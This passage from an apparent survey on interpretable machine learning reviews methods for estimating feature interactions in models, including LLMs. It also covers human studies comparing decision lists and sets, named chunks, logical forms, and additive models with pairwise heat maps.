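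Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on reviews and DROP passages of 256–512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64–128 sentences, and captioned images with 60–85 image patches and words. The models were DistilBERT, Llama 3 models and the image-and-text model CLIP. For 100 inputs, their budgets would be about 1,300 to 5,300 model calls. Across these budgets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than an additive model. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls, but was only three to five times as fast overall because fitting the trees takes time. With so few calls, SPEX was often less faithful than the additive model.

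ProxySPEX is weak at finding interactions without a hierarchy. In an exclusive-or of five inputs, no single split improves the predictions, so the trees have no basis for choosing one. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with artificial functions made of ten five-way terms and no smaller ones, on which the trees did badly.

The method also works for other things that can be removed, such as attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Butler and colleagues applied it to 96 attention heads in groups of three layers of a Llama model. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the model's accuracy in the last three layers than in the first three. Explanations that score each head separately would therefore be more misleading for late layers than for early ones.

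### Better estimates in 2026

ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the fitted trees, which may differ from those of the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction. The model's output is the trees' prediction plus an error, so its interactions are those of the trees plus those of the error. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, calculates the trees' interactions exactly and estimates the error's interactions from the outputs already recorded. It calculates the trees' interactions directly from the leaves, which avoids a calculation that can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees.

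The correction can make the estimates worse. For interactions of order *k* among *n* inputs, the bound on its variance grows with *n* to the power *k* − 1, divided by the number of calls. For triples among 100 inputs, this power is 10,000, so an analyst would need far more than 10,000 calls to keep the bound small. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of calls is much larger than this power.

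Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets. In most cases they compared its estimates with the true interaction values, which is a stricter test than checking predictions on new masks. For small inputs they computed the true values by trying every subset of features. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an established regression method, often by orders of magnitude, and also worked with more than 1,000 features. Many of the models explained were boosted trees, which could favour a tree-based method, but it was also more accurate than the alternatives on other kinds of model.

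A different assumption suits inputs with a known structure, such as molecules. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a tensor network, which has a small table of numbers for each atom, linked along the molecule's bonds. The product of these tables predicts the model's output for any set of atoms. Distant atoms can interact only through the atoms between them, so the method works best when interactions are mostly local. On molecules with up to 20 atoms, its estimates of pairwise interactions had a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with the exact values (1 would mean identical proportions). The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer model calls than sampling, but in one comparison it took 198 seconds to produce a single explanation, while an exact method designed for graph networks took 12.

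Their work also shows why accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate interactions. If the fitted network is wrong by at most *ε* on every subset, a Shapley value can be wrong by 2*ε*, a pairwise interaction by 4*ε* and a three-way interaction by 8*ε*. Faithfulness measures average error, so it doesn't guarantee that bound. In one test, the similarity between the estimated and true three-way interactions was only 0.48, but it rose to 0.91 when the sample included more subsets that differed by neighbouring atoms. It is therefore worth checking three-way interactions directly, on cases small enough to compute exactly, before reporting them.

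### Interactions that change with the format of a prompt

Even exact interactions may describe only one version of a prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 open models multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. They treated the words of the question and the options as inputs and tried every combination of masked inputs, so the results don't depend on a search like SPEX. They measured AND interactions, which need every word in a group to be present, and OR interactions, which need at least one.

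In one example, a model had to say which animal does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" barely affected the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", which went from 0.62 to 0.61. But the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model's answer changed from right to wrong.

Qin and colleagues counted an interaction as unstable if it changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. In example cases where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of the large interactions were still unstable. Interactions between many words were the least stable. Interactions were more stable in larger models, instruction-tuned models and models given worked examples in the prompt, but the improvement was mostly in interactions between only a few words.

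Qin and colleagues conclude that models represent complicated patterns unreliably, but some of the instability may come from how the interactions are measured. Their AND interactions are Möbius terms, each of which combines many outputs, so small changes in those outputs can add up. There are also many ways to divide an output between AND and OR interactions, and the division that gives the fewest large terms may change with the format. An explanation that lists these interactions could therefore change greatly even when the model's answer stays the same. Repeating the analysis with a trivial change of format would show which terms are stable enough to report.

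### Lists too long to read

Butler and colleagues needed about 200 Fourier terms to keep the full faithfulness of ProxySPEX on reviews and captioned images. That is a small fraction of the possible terms, but far more than anyone can combine in their head. A shorter list is easier to read but predicts the model's output less accurately.

Converting Fourier terms to Möbius terms can make an explanation shorter or longer. If a model responds only when five words are all present, the 32 Fourier terms become a single Möbius term, which a reader can understand as "all five together". For an exclusive-or of five words, one Fourier term becomes 31 Möbius terms and a constant. An analyst may need to try both forms and, if the Fourier form is shorter, explain that each term depends on whether the number of its words present is even or odd.

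Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading through interactions can be slow, and Butler and colleagues say that interactions are harder to parse than separate scores. None of these studies asked people to predict a model's output from the interactions. The nearest comparison with human judgement uses HotpotQA, where annotators marked the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's ten strongest interactions matched the marked sentences better than those of two other interaction indices. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. This shows that SPEX can find relevant sentences, but it doesn't show that a reader could use the interactions to predict how the model would answer if one of those sentences were removed.

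For that question, the reader needs only the Möbius terms that include the missing sentence, and software could hide the rest. If the sentence belongs to a dozen overlapping groups, the reader still has to add up a dozen numbers.

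## Writing combinations as rules and named concepts

A rule can state a combination without giving the reader any numbers to add. To use the rule "if the customer smokes and has high body mass, the cost is high", a reader only has to check whether both conditions hold. But if a high cost means 10 or more, the rule doesn't distinguish the customer under 50 who costs 14 from the older one who costs 31, and it doesn't show how much either factor adds. The rule also doesn't prove that the features interact in the model's score, since an additive score with a cut-off can produce the same rule.

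Most models need several rules, and the way those rules are connected decides how much a reader has to combine.

### Rules that stand alone and rules that depend on order

A decision list is a sequence of rules in which each rule after the first begins with "else if" and applies only when all the earlier ones have failed. Each rule in a decision set states its conditions in full, and the rules have no order.

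Suppose an insurer sorts the eight kinds of customer in the table that includes age into three cost bands: low (below 5), medium (5 to 9) and high (10 or more). A decision list can do this with four rules.

1. If the customer smokes and has high body mass, the cost is high.
2. Else if the customer smokes, the cost is medium.
3. Else if the customer has high body mass and is 50 or over, the cost is medium.
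4. Else the cost is low.

| Rule | Conditions on the page | Who it really covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Smoker, high body mass | Smokers with high body mass |
| 2 | Smoker | Smokers with normal body mass |
| 3 | High body mass, 50 or over | Non-smokers of 50 or over with high body mass |
| 4 | None | Non-smokers who have normal body mass, are under 50, or both |

Someone who read the second rule alone would put every smoker in the medium band. Only the order of the rules shows that body mass matters for smokers. The last rule is the hardest to interpret, although it looks the simplest, because the reader has to remember that three earlier conditions failed. The first two failures leave only non-smokers. The third means that the customer does not have both high body mass and an age of 50 or over, so the reader must work out that at least one of these is missing.

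A decision set for the same bands needs five rules:

- If the customer smokes and has high body mass, the cost is high.
- If the customer smokes and has normal body mass, the cost is medium.
- If the customer does not smoke, has high body mass and is 50 or over, the cost is medium.
- If the customer does not smoke and has normal body mass, the cost is low.
- If the customer does not smoke and is under 50, the cost is low.

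The set contains eleven conditions in total, and the list contains five. In *Interpretable Decision Sets*, Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) argue that the length of a rule in a list should include the conditions of every rule above it as well as its own. By this measure, the third rule of the list has five conditions, while its counterpart in the set has three.

Rules in a set can't always be read on their own, however. If no rule applies to a case, the model gives a default answer, and if several apply, it needs a way to break the tie. In one of Lakkaraju and colleagues' sets, one rule diagnoses lung cancer in smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another diagnoses diabetes in smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a threshold. A 65-year-old smoker could match both. The model then follows whichever rule did better on the training data, but a reader can't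 tell from the rules which one that is. In the paper's three datasets, the model used the default or the tie-break for 14 to 22 per cent of cases. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) calls the problem "negative overlap" and suggests that it is why earlier researchers did not try to give formal explanations for decision sets. The insurance set avoids this problem because the only two rules that can apply to the same customer give the same answer.

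### How well people read sets and lists

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested decision sets and decision lists on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw one of two models, both learned from the same medical records, and answered twelve questions. Ten true-or-false questions gave a few facts about a patient and asked whether they were enough to be sure the patient had a particular disease. The other two asked for a written description of all the patients the model would diagnose with a disease.

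| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions answered correctly | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Written descriptions judged correct | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |

Students' most common mistakes with lists included forgetting that a rule applies only if the earlier rules fail, and describing one disease by the absence of another ("has not been diagnosed with lung cancer"). With both forms, students also described one rule for a disease and overlooked other rules for it.

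The difference in the descriptions is very large, but it may not be entirely due to the word "else". Lakkaraju and colleagues learned the set with their own algorithm, which favours short rules that rarely overlap, and the list with an existing one, so the two models contained different rules. A cleaner test would write one model in both forms, as in the insurance example. The time and length figures for lists are also based on very few answers. If half the students saw the list, only about eight of their descriptions were correct.

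The questions also favored rule sets over rule lists. To describe everyone with a disease, a reader must gather all the rules that predict it and, in a list, also exclude the patients whom earlier rules capture. Predicting the output for one fully described patient is easier, because the reader can go down the list and stop at the first rule that fits. Lists may therefore do better on this second task, known as forward simulation, than they did here.

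### The time cost of an extra chunk

Two years after proposing that the number of cognitive chunks might matter, Doshi-Velez and Kim helped test the idea. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. Participants used decision sets about imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The rules gave either the foods an alien liked in different settings (the recipe domain) or the drugs that would treat its symptoms (the clinical domain). The researchers wrote the rules by hand and gave both domains the same logical structure.

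They ran three experiments in each domain. One varied the size of the decision set, with 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each line's output. Another varied the number of chunks, with 1, 3 or 5. The third varied how often the inputs that mattered appeared in the rules, from two to five times.

A chunk in these experiments was a combination of inputs joined by "and" and "or". Half the decision sets in the chunk experiments defined and named each combination on its own line, then used the name in the rules. The other half included the full combination wherever it was needed. An insurer could similarly define "high-strain" as "smokes and has high body mass" and write rules about high-strain customers, or repeat the two conditions in each rule.

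Every participant did three tasks. They predicted a recommendation that would suit the alien (simulation), checked whether a given recommendation would suit it (verification), and judged whether that answer would be different if one input were different (counterfactual). The table shows the estimated effect, in seconds, of each change on the time participants took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the decision set | Clinical | Recipe |
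|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more chunk | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Chunks written inside the rules instead of named separately | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of the relevant inputs | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Adding a chunk and naming chunks had statistically significant effects in both domains, but repetition had no significant effect in either. Size had a significant effect only in the clinical domain, according to the p-values in the paper's table, although the paper's text names the recipe domain instead.

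None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this made people slow down when a task was harder, rather than make more mistakes. In pilot studies, people under time pressure guessed, and accuracy fell. Extra chunks may therefore still reduce accuracy, especially when readers are in a hurry.

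The kind of task mattered more consistently. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, depending on the experiment, and people got more of them wrong. Lage and colleagues suspect that people first worked out the original answer and then did the extra reasoning. Since the types of complexity had similar effects in all three tasks, they suggest that researchers could use the quicker simulation task to compare explanations. That may hold for the length of a decision set, but it is riskier for interactions, which a simulation task can miss.

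Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry less about repeated terms and more about length and new concepts. They treat repetition as equivalent to overlap between rules, which Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to minimise, but one can occur without the other. Smoking appears in all five rules of the insurance set, yet no customer matches two rules that disagree. A repeated term adds at most a second or two of searching, whereas two conflicting rules leave the reader without an answer.

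### Why naming a combination slowed people down

Lage and colleagues expected names to help, since a name replaces a long condition with a short one. They offer two possible reasons for the opposite result. Separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan, or people may prefer to find the answer in one long line instead of going back and forth between two short ones. The experiments did not test either reason. A longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), suggests that highlighting the relevant inputs might remove the disadvantage.

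The extra lines explain only part of the delay. Naming three chunks adds three lines, which would take readers about 3 more seconds at the rate found in the size experiments. But readers could skip most of the lines in those experiments, while they needed every chunk in the chunk experiments to find the answer. The 6 seconds per chunk is therefore the time it takes to work through another combination. Glancing past an irrelevant one would probably take less time.

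The design also gave names little chance to help. Writing out a combination of *k* conditions in *m* places takes *k* × *m* mentions, while defining it once and then using its name takes *k* + *m*. For two conditions used twice, both approaches take four mentions. For three conditions used five times, naming cuts 15 mentions to 8. Each named chunk in the experiments appeared only twice in the rules. Each question also involved a new alien with the terms shuffled, so participants could never become familiar with a concept. Lage and colleagues list familiarity and the number of uses as factors to vary in future work.

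In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2016), Schmid, Zeller and colleagues studied a concept that people already knew. They gave 78 cognitive science students a family tree and short logic programs that defined relations such as "grandparent" without naming them. Some versions included an extra concept that meant "parent" but was labelled only "p1". This concept shortens the definition of a great-grandparent from eight rules to three. Without it, the program needs a separate rule for each sequence of mothers and fathers over three generations (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). With it, one rule defines a great-grandparent as a parent of a parent of a parent, and two more define a parent as a mother or a father.

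The students then answered seven questions about each program. Adding the concept did not help in general. The only sign of a benefit was in the great-grandparent program, when "mother" and "father" had also been replaced by meaningless labels and the students had not yet been asked what the program meant. In that case, students answered about 1.6 more questions correctly with the concept, but the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.09) and came from only about 20 students.

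Students who recognised what a program meant scored higher on average. Those who correctly named the great-grandparent relation averaged 6.8 correct answers, against 5.8 for those who gave a wrong name. For "ancestor", a relation defined partly in terms of itself, the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. Naming was probably more a sign of understanding than a cause of it, because scores did not generally improve when Schmid and colleagues asked some students to think of a name before answering. Familiar labels for the basic relations seemed to help. Average scores were higher with "mother" and "father" than with "q1" and "q2" for all four programs, although the difference was clearly significant for only one. In a later paper, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues concluded that a program's complexity and the presence of anonymous concepts both affect how well people understand it.

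The two sets of experiments are compatible. Lage and colleagues timed people who used a new name twice and never saw it again. Schmid and colleagues mainly counted correct answers, and found a hint of a benefit when the concept was familiar and removed five of the eight rules. Neither group compared familiar and unfamiliar concepts while holding the number of uses fixed, which would be the most useful experiment for designers.

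Lage and colleagues kept only 367 of their 900 participants, or 52 to 70 per experiment, mostly because they excluded anyone who could not get a full set of three practice questions right. The estimates therefore describe people who already handled logical rules fairly well. The main experiments varied the number of chunks and whether they had names, but not the function that combined them, so they did not compare additive combinations with exclusive-or, or monotone ones with reversals. In pilot studies, it made no significant difference whether extra terms were joined by "and" or by "or". The results show that combining more things takes longer, but not whether some kinds of interaction are harder than others.

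### Whether the logical form matters

The same combination can be written in several equivalent ways. The insurer's low band covers:

- anyone who does not smoke and has normal body mass, or does not smoke and is under 50;
- anyone who does not smoke, and who has normal body mass or is under 50;
- anyone for whom none of the following is true: they smoke; they are 50 or over with high body mass.

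Many researchers assume that the first form, an "or" of several "ands", is the easiest to read. Booth, Muise and Shah tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map* (2019) with 25 people, who each answered 60 questions about artificial agents that drove on a motorway, sorted emergency patients or played a hand game. Participants read when an agent takes an action, written as an indented list in ordinary words, and decided whether it would do so in a given situation. The researchers designed some agents to behave badly so that participants could not rely on common sense alone.

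People answered correctly 93 per cent of the time, and the "or of ands" did not make them more accurate, faster or more confident than the other forms did. Longer statements took more time but did not noticeably reduce accuracy, as Lage and colleagues also found. The subject matter affected every measure, and most participants found the hand game hardest, partly because it required arithmetic.

Negation was the only feature of the wording that affected accuracy, though the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.046). When asked which connectives were hard, 23 of the 25 participants picked "none of", and one said it required them to "flip the logic". The last rule of a decision list requires the same operation, which may be partly why lists are hard to describe. A designer can avoid it by rewriting the final "else" as a positive condition, as in the first two versions of the low band.

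Booth and colleagues tested many forms with 25 participants, so they could have missed modest differences. They had also dropped two forms after a pilot study because participants would not engage with such long statements, which suggests that form matters at least when it makes statements that long.

Rules become much harder to understand when they have to cover every possible course of events. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) used signal temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". Their 62 participants each read specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, participants judged whether every plan that met it would win, choosing between "valid", "invalid because no plan can meet it" and "invalid because the team could lose".

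Participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid, and they were wrong more often than right about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped there. For example, if a specification requires the team to reach the flag but not to bring it home, people can easily imagine a plan that wins and overlook the ones that don't.

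Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. People who knew formal logic did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* likewise found that researchers and learners make similar mistakes with a related temporal logic. Training may help less than hoped. In *STL*, a follow-up with nearly the same title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had some participants practise through active learning, with or without feedback. Neither kind of practice made a significant difference to accuracy, which was 65 per cent overall.

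Participants in Booth and colleagues' study checked one situation against one statement, while those in Siu and colleagues' study had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. This difference probably explains much of the gap between 93 and 45 per cent, though the studies also differed in logic and subject. An auditor who wants to know whether a set of rules can ever produce an unfair price has a task more like the one in Siu and colleagues' study, so good results on single cases are weak evidence of how well the auditor will do.

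Even simpler tests can make every form look good. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people saw four ways of writing a model that predicted loan outcomes or online fraud, including a formula that multiplies features, a rule that gives directions of effect, and a points-based score. With each form, 92 to 100 per cent of their answers about how a stated condition affected the prediction were correct. But each question concerned only one condition, so these results reveal little about how well people combine several. Preferences varied by profession, with finance and risk staff choosing the directional rule in 57 per cent of assessments and AI researchers choosing the points in 72 per cent.

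Readers who can apply a rule may still want to know the reasoning behind it. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, 12 participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while 12 complained that they were hard to understand, pointing to the lack of reasoning behind the rules. Customers who read "If the customer smokes and has high body mass, the cost is high" learn which combination matters, but not why the two together cost so much more than either alone.

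### Stating, naming or removing a combination

The evidence favours writing a combination out inside the rule when it appears only once or twice. The reader can then check it in one place, and Lage and colleagues' participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when combinations were written out. Positive conditions are safer than "none of" or a long chain of "else if".

Naming a combination makes more sense when it recurs often or when readers already use the concept, as an underwriter might. The name's definition should still be easy to look up, because readers have to break the concept into its features to answer counterfactual questions.

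The remaining option is to train a simpler model without the combination and accept its errors. Results from Lakkaraju and colleagues give an idea of how much accuracy this loses. When they dropped the requirement for short rules from their algorithm, the average rule on the medical data grew from 3.2 conditions to 6.9. The model's score for telling the diseases apart rose from 61.2 to 63.6, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Losing 2.4 points to halve the length of the rules may well be worthwhile, but errors for particular people can be large even when the average loss is small. If the four kinds of customer in the first insurance table are equally common, the additive model that fits them best would charge a smoker with high body mass 12 instead of 14, and a healthy non-smoker nothing.

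## Showing interactions in plots and hierarchies

Plots can show how large a feature's effect is, which rules leave out. They also suit features such as age or heart rate, which a rule has to split into ranges. But an ordinary plot has one axis for a feature and one for its effect, so a designer who wants to show an interaction has to represent the second feature another way, such as with colour, extra curves or a tree of nested groups.

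### One curve per feature and a map for each chosen pair

A generalised additive model has one curve for each feature, and its prediction is the sum of the curves' heights plus a constant. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding terms for a small number of pairs:

score = *β*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

Each *fᵢ* is a curve, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map with one feature on each axis and colour showing the amount to add to the score. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the score is in log-odds.

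In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe how to choose the pairs. They first fit the best model they can with curves alone, then rank all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error each could explain. They decide how many of the top pairs to keep by cross-validation, which tests the model on cases held back from training. Their model of death from pneumonia had 46 features and 1,035 possible pairs. They kept 10 pairs, so a doctor reviewing the model would have 56 plots to read.

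Because the curves are fitted first, each map contains only corrections to them. Adding a map can also change what a curve means, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns, because a model can be divided into main effects and interactions in many ways.

The ten maps barely improved the pneumonia model's accuracy, raising its score from 0.854 to 0.858 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The curves were more useful, because one showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. Asthmatic patients had usually gone straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them, so a hospital that relied on the model might have sent home people who needed that care. Caruana and colleagues could delete or redraw the asthma curve. If asthma had also appeared in a map, they would have had to check that too.

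### Combining two curves and a map for one patient

Suppose a model of this kind has one curve for age, one for cancer, and a map for the pair. The invented numbers below are for a patient aged 80.

| | Without cancer | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.10 | −2.10 |
| Age curve at 80 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Cancer curve | −0.05 | +0.60 |
| Map for age and cancer | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Total score | −1.80 | −1.40 |
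| Predicted risk of death | 14% | 20% |

The cancer curve rises by 0.65, but the value on the map falls by 0.25 at this age, so cancer adds 0.40 to the score. For a patient of 40, the value on the map might rise by 0.50 instead, and cancer would then add 1.15. A reader needs two values from the curve and two from the map to find how much cancer adds to one patient's score.

Eighty-year-olds with cancer are at higher risk than 80-year-olds without it. Someone who looks only at the map may still conclude that these patients are fairly safe, because it shows −0.20 for them in a colour that stands for low risk.

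The last row of the table requires another step, from log-odds to probability. Here, adding 0.40 raises the risk by about 6 percentage points.

Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, tested whether people can take this step. In their example, Alice has a risk of 10 per cent and Bob has a risk of 25 per cent. Both receive the same explanation, that raising a particular feature by one unit adds 1.61 to the score, which multiplies the odds by five. This change would raise Alice's risk to 36 per cent and Bob's to 63 per cent, so only Bob would cross the 50 per cent line into "high risk".

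The researchers analysed answers from 36 AI researchers and practitioners at JPMorgan. In each of six scenarios, participants saw the coefficients of two small models, an input and each model's output, then predicted how the outputs would change if one feature changed. One model was logistic, so its effects add up in log-odds. The other was a linearised version whose effects add up in probability, within the limits of 0 and 1.

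Participants were only slightly better at predicting the direction of the change with the linearised model than with the logistic model (by 3 to 16 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence). When they chose the approximate size of the change, the advantage was between 23 and 50 points. With the logistic model, "don't know" was the most common answer about size, followed by wrong answers.

Dervovic and colleagues did not tell participants what kind of models these were, so many may not have realised that they needed to convert anything. The study is therefore better evidence about what people infer from coefficients alone than about whether they could do the conversion with instructions. The models also had only two features and no interaction terms, so they were easier to read than curves and maps.

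The linearised version turns every risk below about 7 per cent into 0 and every risk above about 93 per cent into 1. This would be a serious problem for pneumonia, where doctors want to know which patients are safe enough to treat at home. Printing the predicted risk before and after a change would avoid the conversion without altering the model.

### The study with twelve doctors

Caruana and colleagues called pairwise terms intelligible because a heat map can display them. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested this claim with 12 doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive care department of University Hospital Münster. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents.

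The model used the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Hegselmann and colleagues trained it on records from a Boston hospital, using the mean and standard deviation of 17 measurements, which gave 34 curves. They kept 34 of the 561 possible maps, and dropping the rest hardly affected accuracy (0.850 instead of 0.852, on the same scale as before). Using fewer features lowered accuracy more, as a version with 714 features scored 0.872. But that version could have had more than 250,000 maps, far too many for anyone to review.

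The doctors watched a ten-minute introductory video and then reviewed four curves and four maps. Half of each agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. For every plot, the doctors:

- read off the risk score for a given value or pair of values;
- found a value or pair of values that would give a certain score;
- judged three to five statements about the plot as true or false;
- decided whether to include the plot in the model;
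- rated how certain they were that they understood it, on a seven-point scale;
- wrote down what made it easier or harder to interpret.

| | All | Scientific background | Specialists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values read correctly (192 answers) | 91% | 89% | 100% | 84% |
| Statements judged correctly (360 answers) | 83% | 82% | 89% | 78% |
| Median certainty | Certain | Certain | Between certain and slightly uncertain | Slightly uncertain |

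Guessing would get about half the statements right, so 83 per cent shows that the doctors understood much of what they saw. Hegselmann and colleagues give a margin of 2 points either way, but the true uncertainty is larger because they treat the 360 answers as independent, when all of them came from 12 people looking at the same eight plots. The specialists were the most accurate group but were less certain than the doctors with a scientific background, so certainty was a poor guide to who had understood best.

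The paper compares curves and maps in a chart, without printing separate percentages, and reports no large difference. This is surprising because the maps have an extra dimension. One possible reason is that doctors had practised on the four curves, which all came before the maps in the questionnaire. Another is that the statements about maps rarely tested the interaction itself. Most of the 13 statements concerned one region of the map, or the effect of one feature while the other stayed fixed. Only one required doctors to compare a feature's effect at two levels of the other, by judging whether blood pressure was related to risk in a similar way for two groups of patients.

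The questions were also written as if each plot were complete. For one question, doctors used the map of heart rate and temperature to judge the statement that a heart rate over 120 is associated with a higher risk. In the model, the risk also depends on the separate curve for heart rate and on any other map that includes it, so an answer that fits the map could still be wrong about the model. Doctors never had to add up the plots for a patient, so the 83 per cent measures only how well they read single plots, which is the first step in using the model.

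The doctors barely agreed on which plots to include, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement. They think some doctors accepted doubtful plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others accepted only plots that matched their medical knowledge. A hospital that wants doctors to check a model would first have to settle on a standard for accepting plots.

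The most common complaints were about maps with weak signals and no sharp borders, and about risks that fluctuated with small changes in a measurement (seven comments each). Others were about bins too small to see or find with the cursor, and strange behaviour at extreme values. The signals looked weak partly because Hegselmann and colleagues used the same risk scale for curves and maps, which lets readers compare the sizes of their effects but leaves most maps pale. A separate scale for the maps would make the patterns visible, but could make a tiny interaction look important.

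One doctor found the units, labelled "log10-odds", difficult. The label may also be wrong, because the paper converts the model's base score of −2.48 to a risk of 7.71 per cent, which is correct only for natural logarithms. A step of 0.1 on a plot multiplies the odds by 1.26 if the logarithms are base 10, but by 1.11 if they are natural.

Finally, some features were so closely related that doctors could not judge their plots separately. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, appeared both as a total and as its three components, each with its own curve. A patient's level of consciousness therefore affected several plots, even without an interaction.

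### What makes a curve hard to read

The doctors' complaints about fluctuating risks fit with two attempts to measure how hard a curve is to read. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) divides a curve into "visual chunks" wherever it switches between rising and falling, so a curve with three turns has four chunks.

To find out how much time chunks take, they asked 305 people to study one of 27 displays about house prices until they could answer questions from memory. People took longer when there were more curves, but for a given number of curves, the fitted model showed slightly shorter times with more chunks. Because all the displays had about 3.4 chunks per curve, the researchers combined the two effects into one small increase in time per chunk. So the experiment is better evidence about the number of curves than about the number of turns.

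In the main study, 398 people each saw one of three displays: straight-line effects drawn as bars, a full set of curves, or a mixture in which some curves were smoothed, replaced by bars or removed. The full curves took longest to read and were the hardest to redraw from memory. But when people could see the display again, those with the full curves were the most accurate at predicting how a change in one feature would affect the price. Those with bars were the least accurate, and some found the multiplication that the bars required difficult. A display that is quick to read and easy to remember can therefore be worse for answering counterfactual questions.

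These results come from people who were good at reading charts. About four in five of the people who attempted the main study failed its screening test, so Abdul and colleagues doubted that most lay users could interpret such explanations.

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, had 57 people rate the mental effort of reading curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The 144 plots came from three kinds of additive model trained on 20 datasets, and at least 12 people rated each. The number of turns explained 73.2 per cent of the variance in the plots' average ratings, or 86.4 per cent after a logarithmic transformation. Counting visual chunks did almost as well, at 85.7 per cent. The best formula was

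effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of turns).

The first turn adds almost a full point to the predicted rating, while the twelfth adds only about a tenth. The prediction is 3.9 for a smooth curve with 4 turns and 7.1 for a jagged one with 50.

The 86.4 per cent figure describes ratings of effort, averaged over many people, and does not directly measure understanding. Kruschel and colleagues mention, however, a preliminary analysis in which people made more errors reading values from the curves that the formula rated as harder. The researchers had removed the labels from the plots, so people could not use knowledge of the subject, which might make a curve easier to follow or lead them to see what they expected.

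Both studies concern curves for single features, and neither tested pair maps. Abdul and colleagues note that a measure for maps would have to consider how people perceive areas and small differences in colour. Until someone develops one, designers have no tested way to predict how hard a map will be to read.

### Simpler maps and extra curves

Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps produced by current methods are too irregular to check against what experts know. Koike's model uses only maps, each with a single hill or valley, and training selects the pair of features for each one. On data about hourly bicycle hire, 15 such maps had a typical error of 66 rentals, compared with 100 for a standard model with curves alone and 49 for the same method with unrestricted maps. The simpler maps therefore kept most of the accuracy gained from interactions on this dataset. Koike did not test whether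 people find them easier to read.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) replaces the map with several curves. Each feature has one plot, which can show different curves for different conditions. In the bicycle data, the plot for the hour has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. The standard model spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven maps. A reader of that model needs 16 values, two from each plot, to work out how a change in the hour affects the prediction.

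Conditional curves can also show higher-order interactions, which pair maps cannot. For example, a curve that applies only on working days in the second year shows a three-way interaction between hour, type of day and year.

They can mislead readers too. Temperature has separate curves for different hours because it matters during the day but barely at night. Moving from night to day therefore changes temperature's contribution as well, even though the temperature stays the same. The paper marks such jumps on the plot for the hour with a dotted line and an arrow, but a reader who ignores them will miscalculate the change.

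The paper also reports a small study in which 25 people each used both displays and answered questions more accurately with conditional curves than with heat maps.

### Curves for cases like this one

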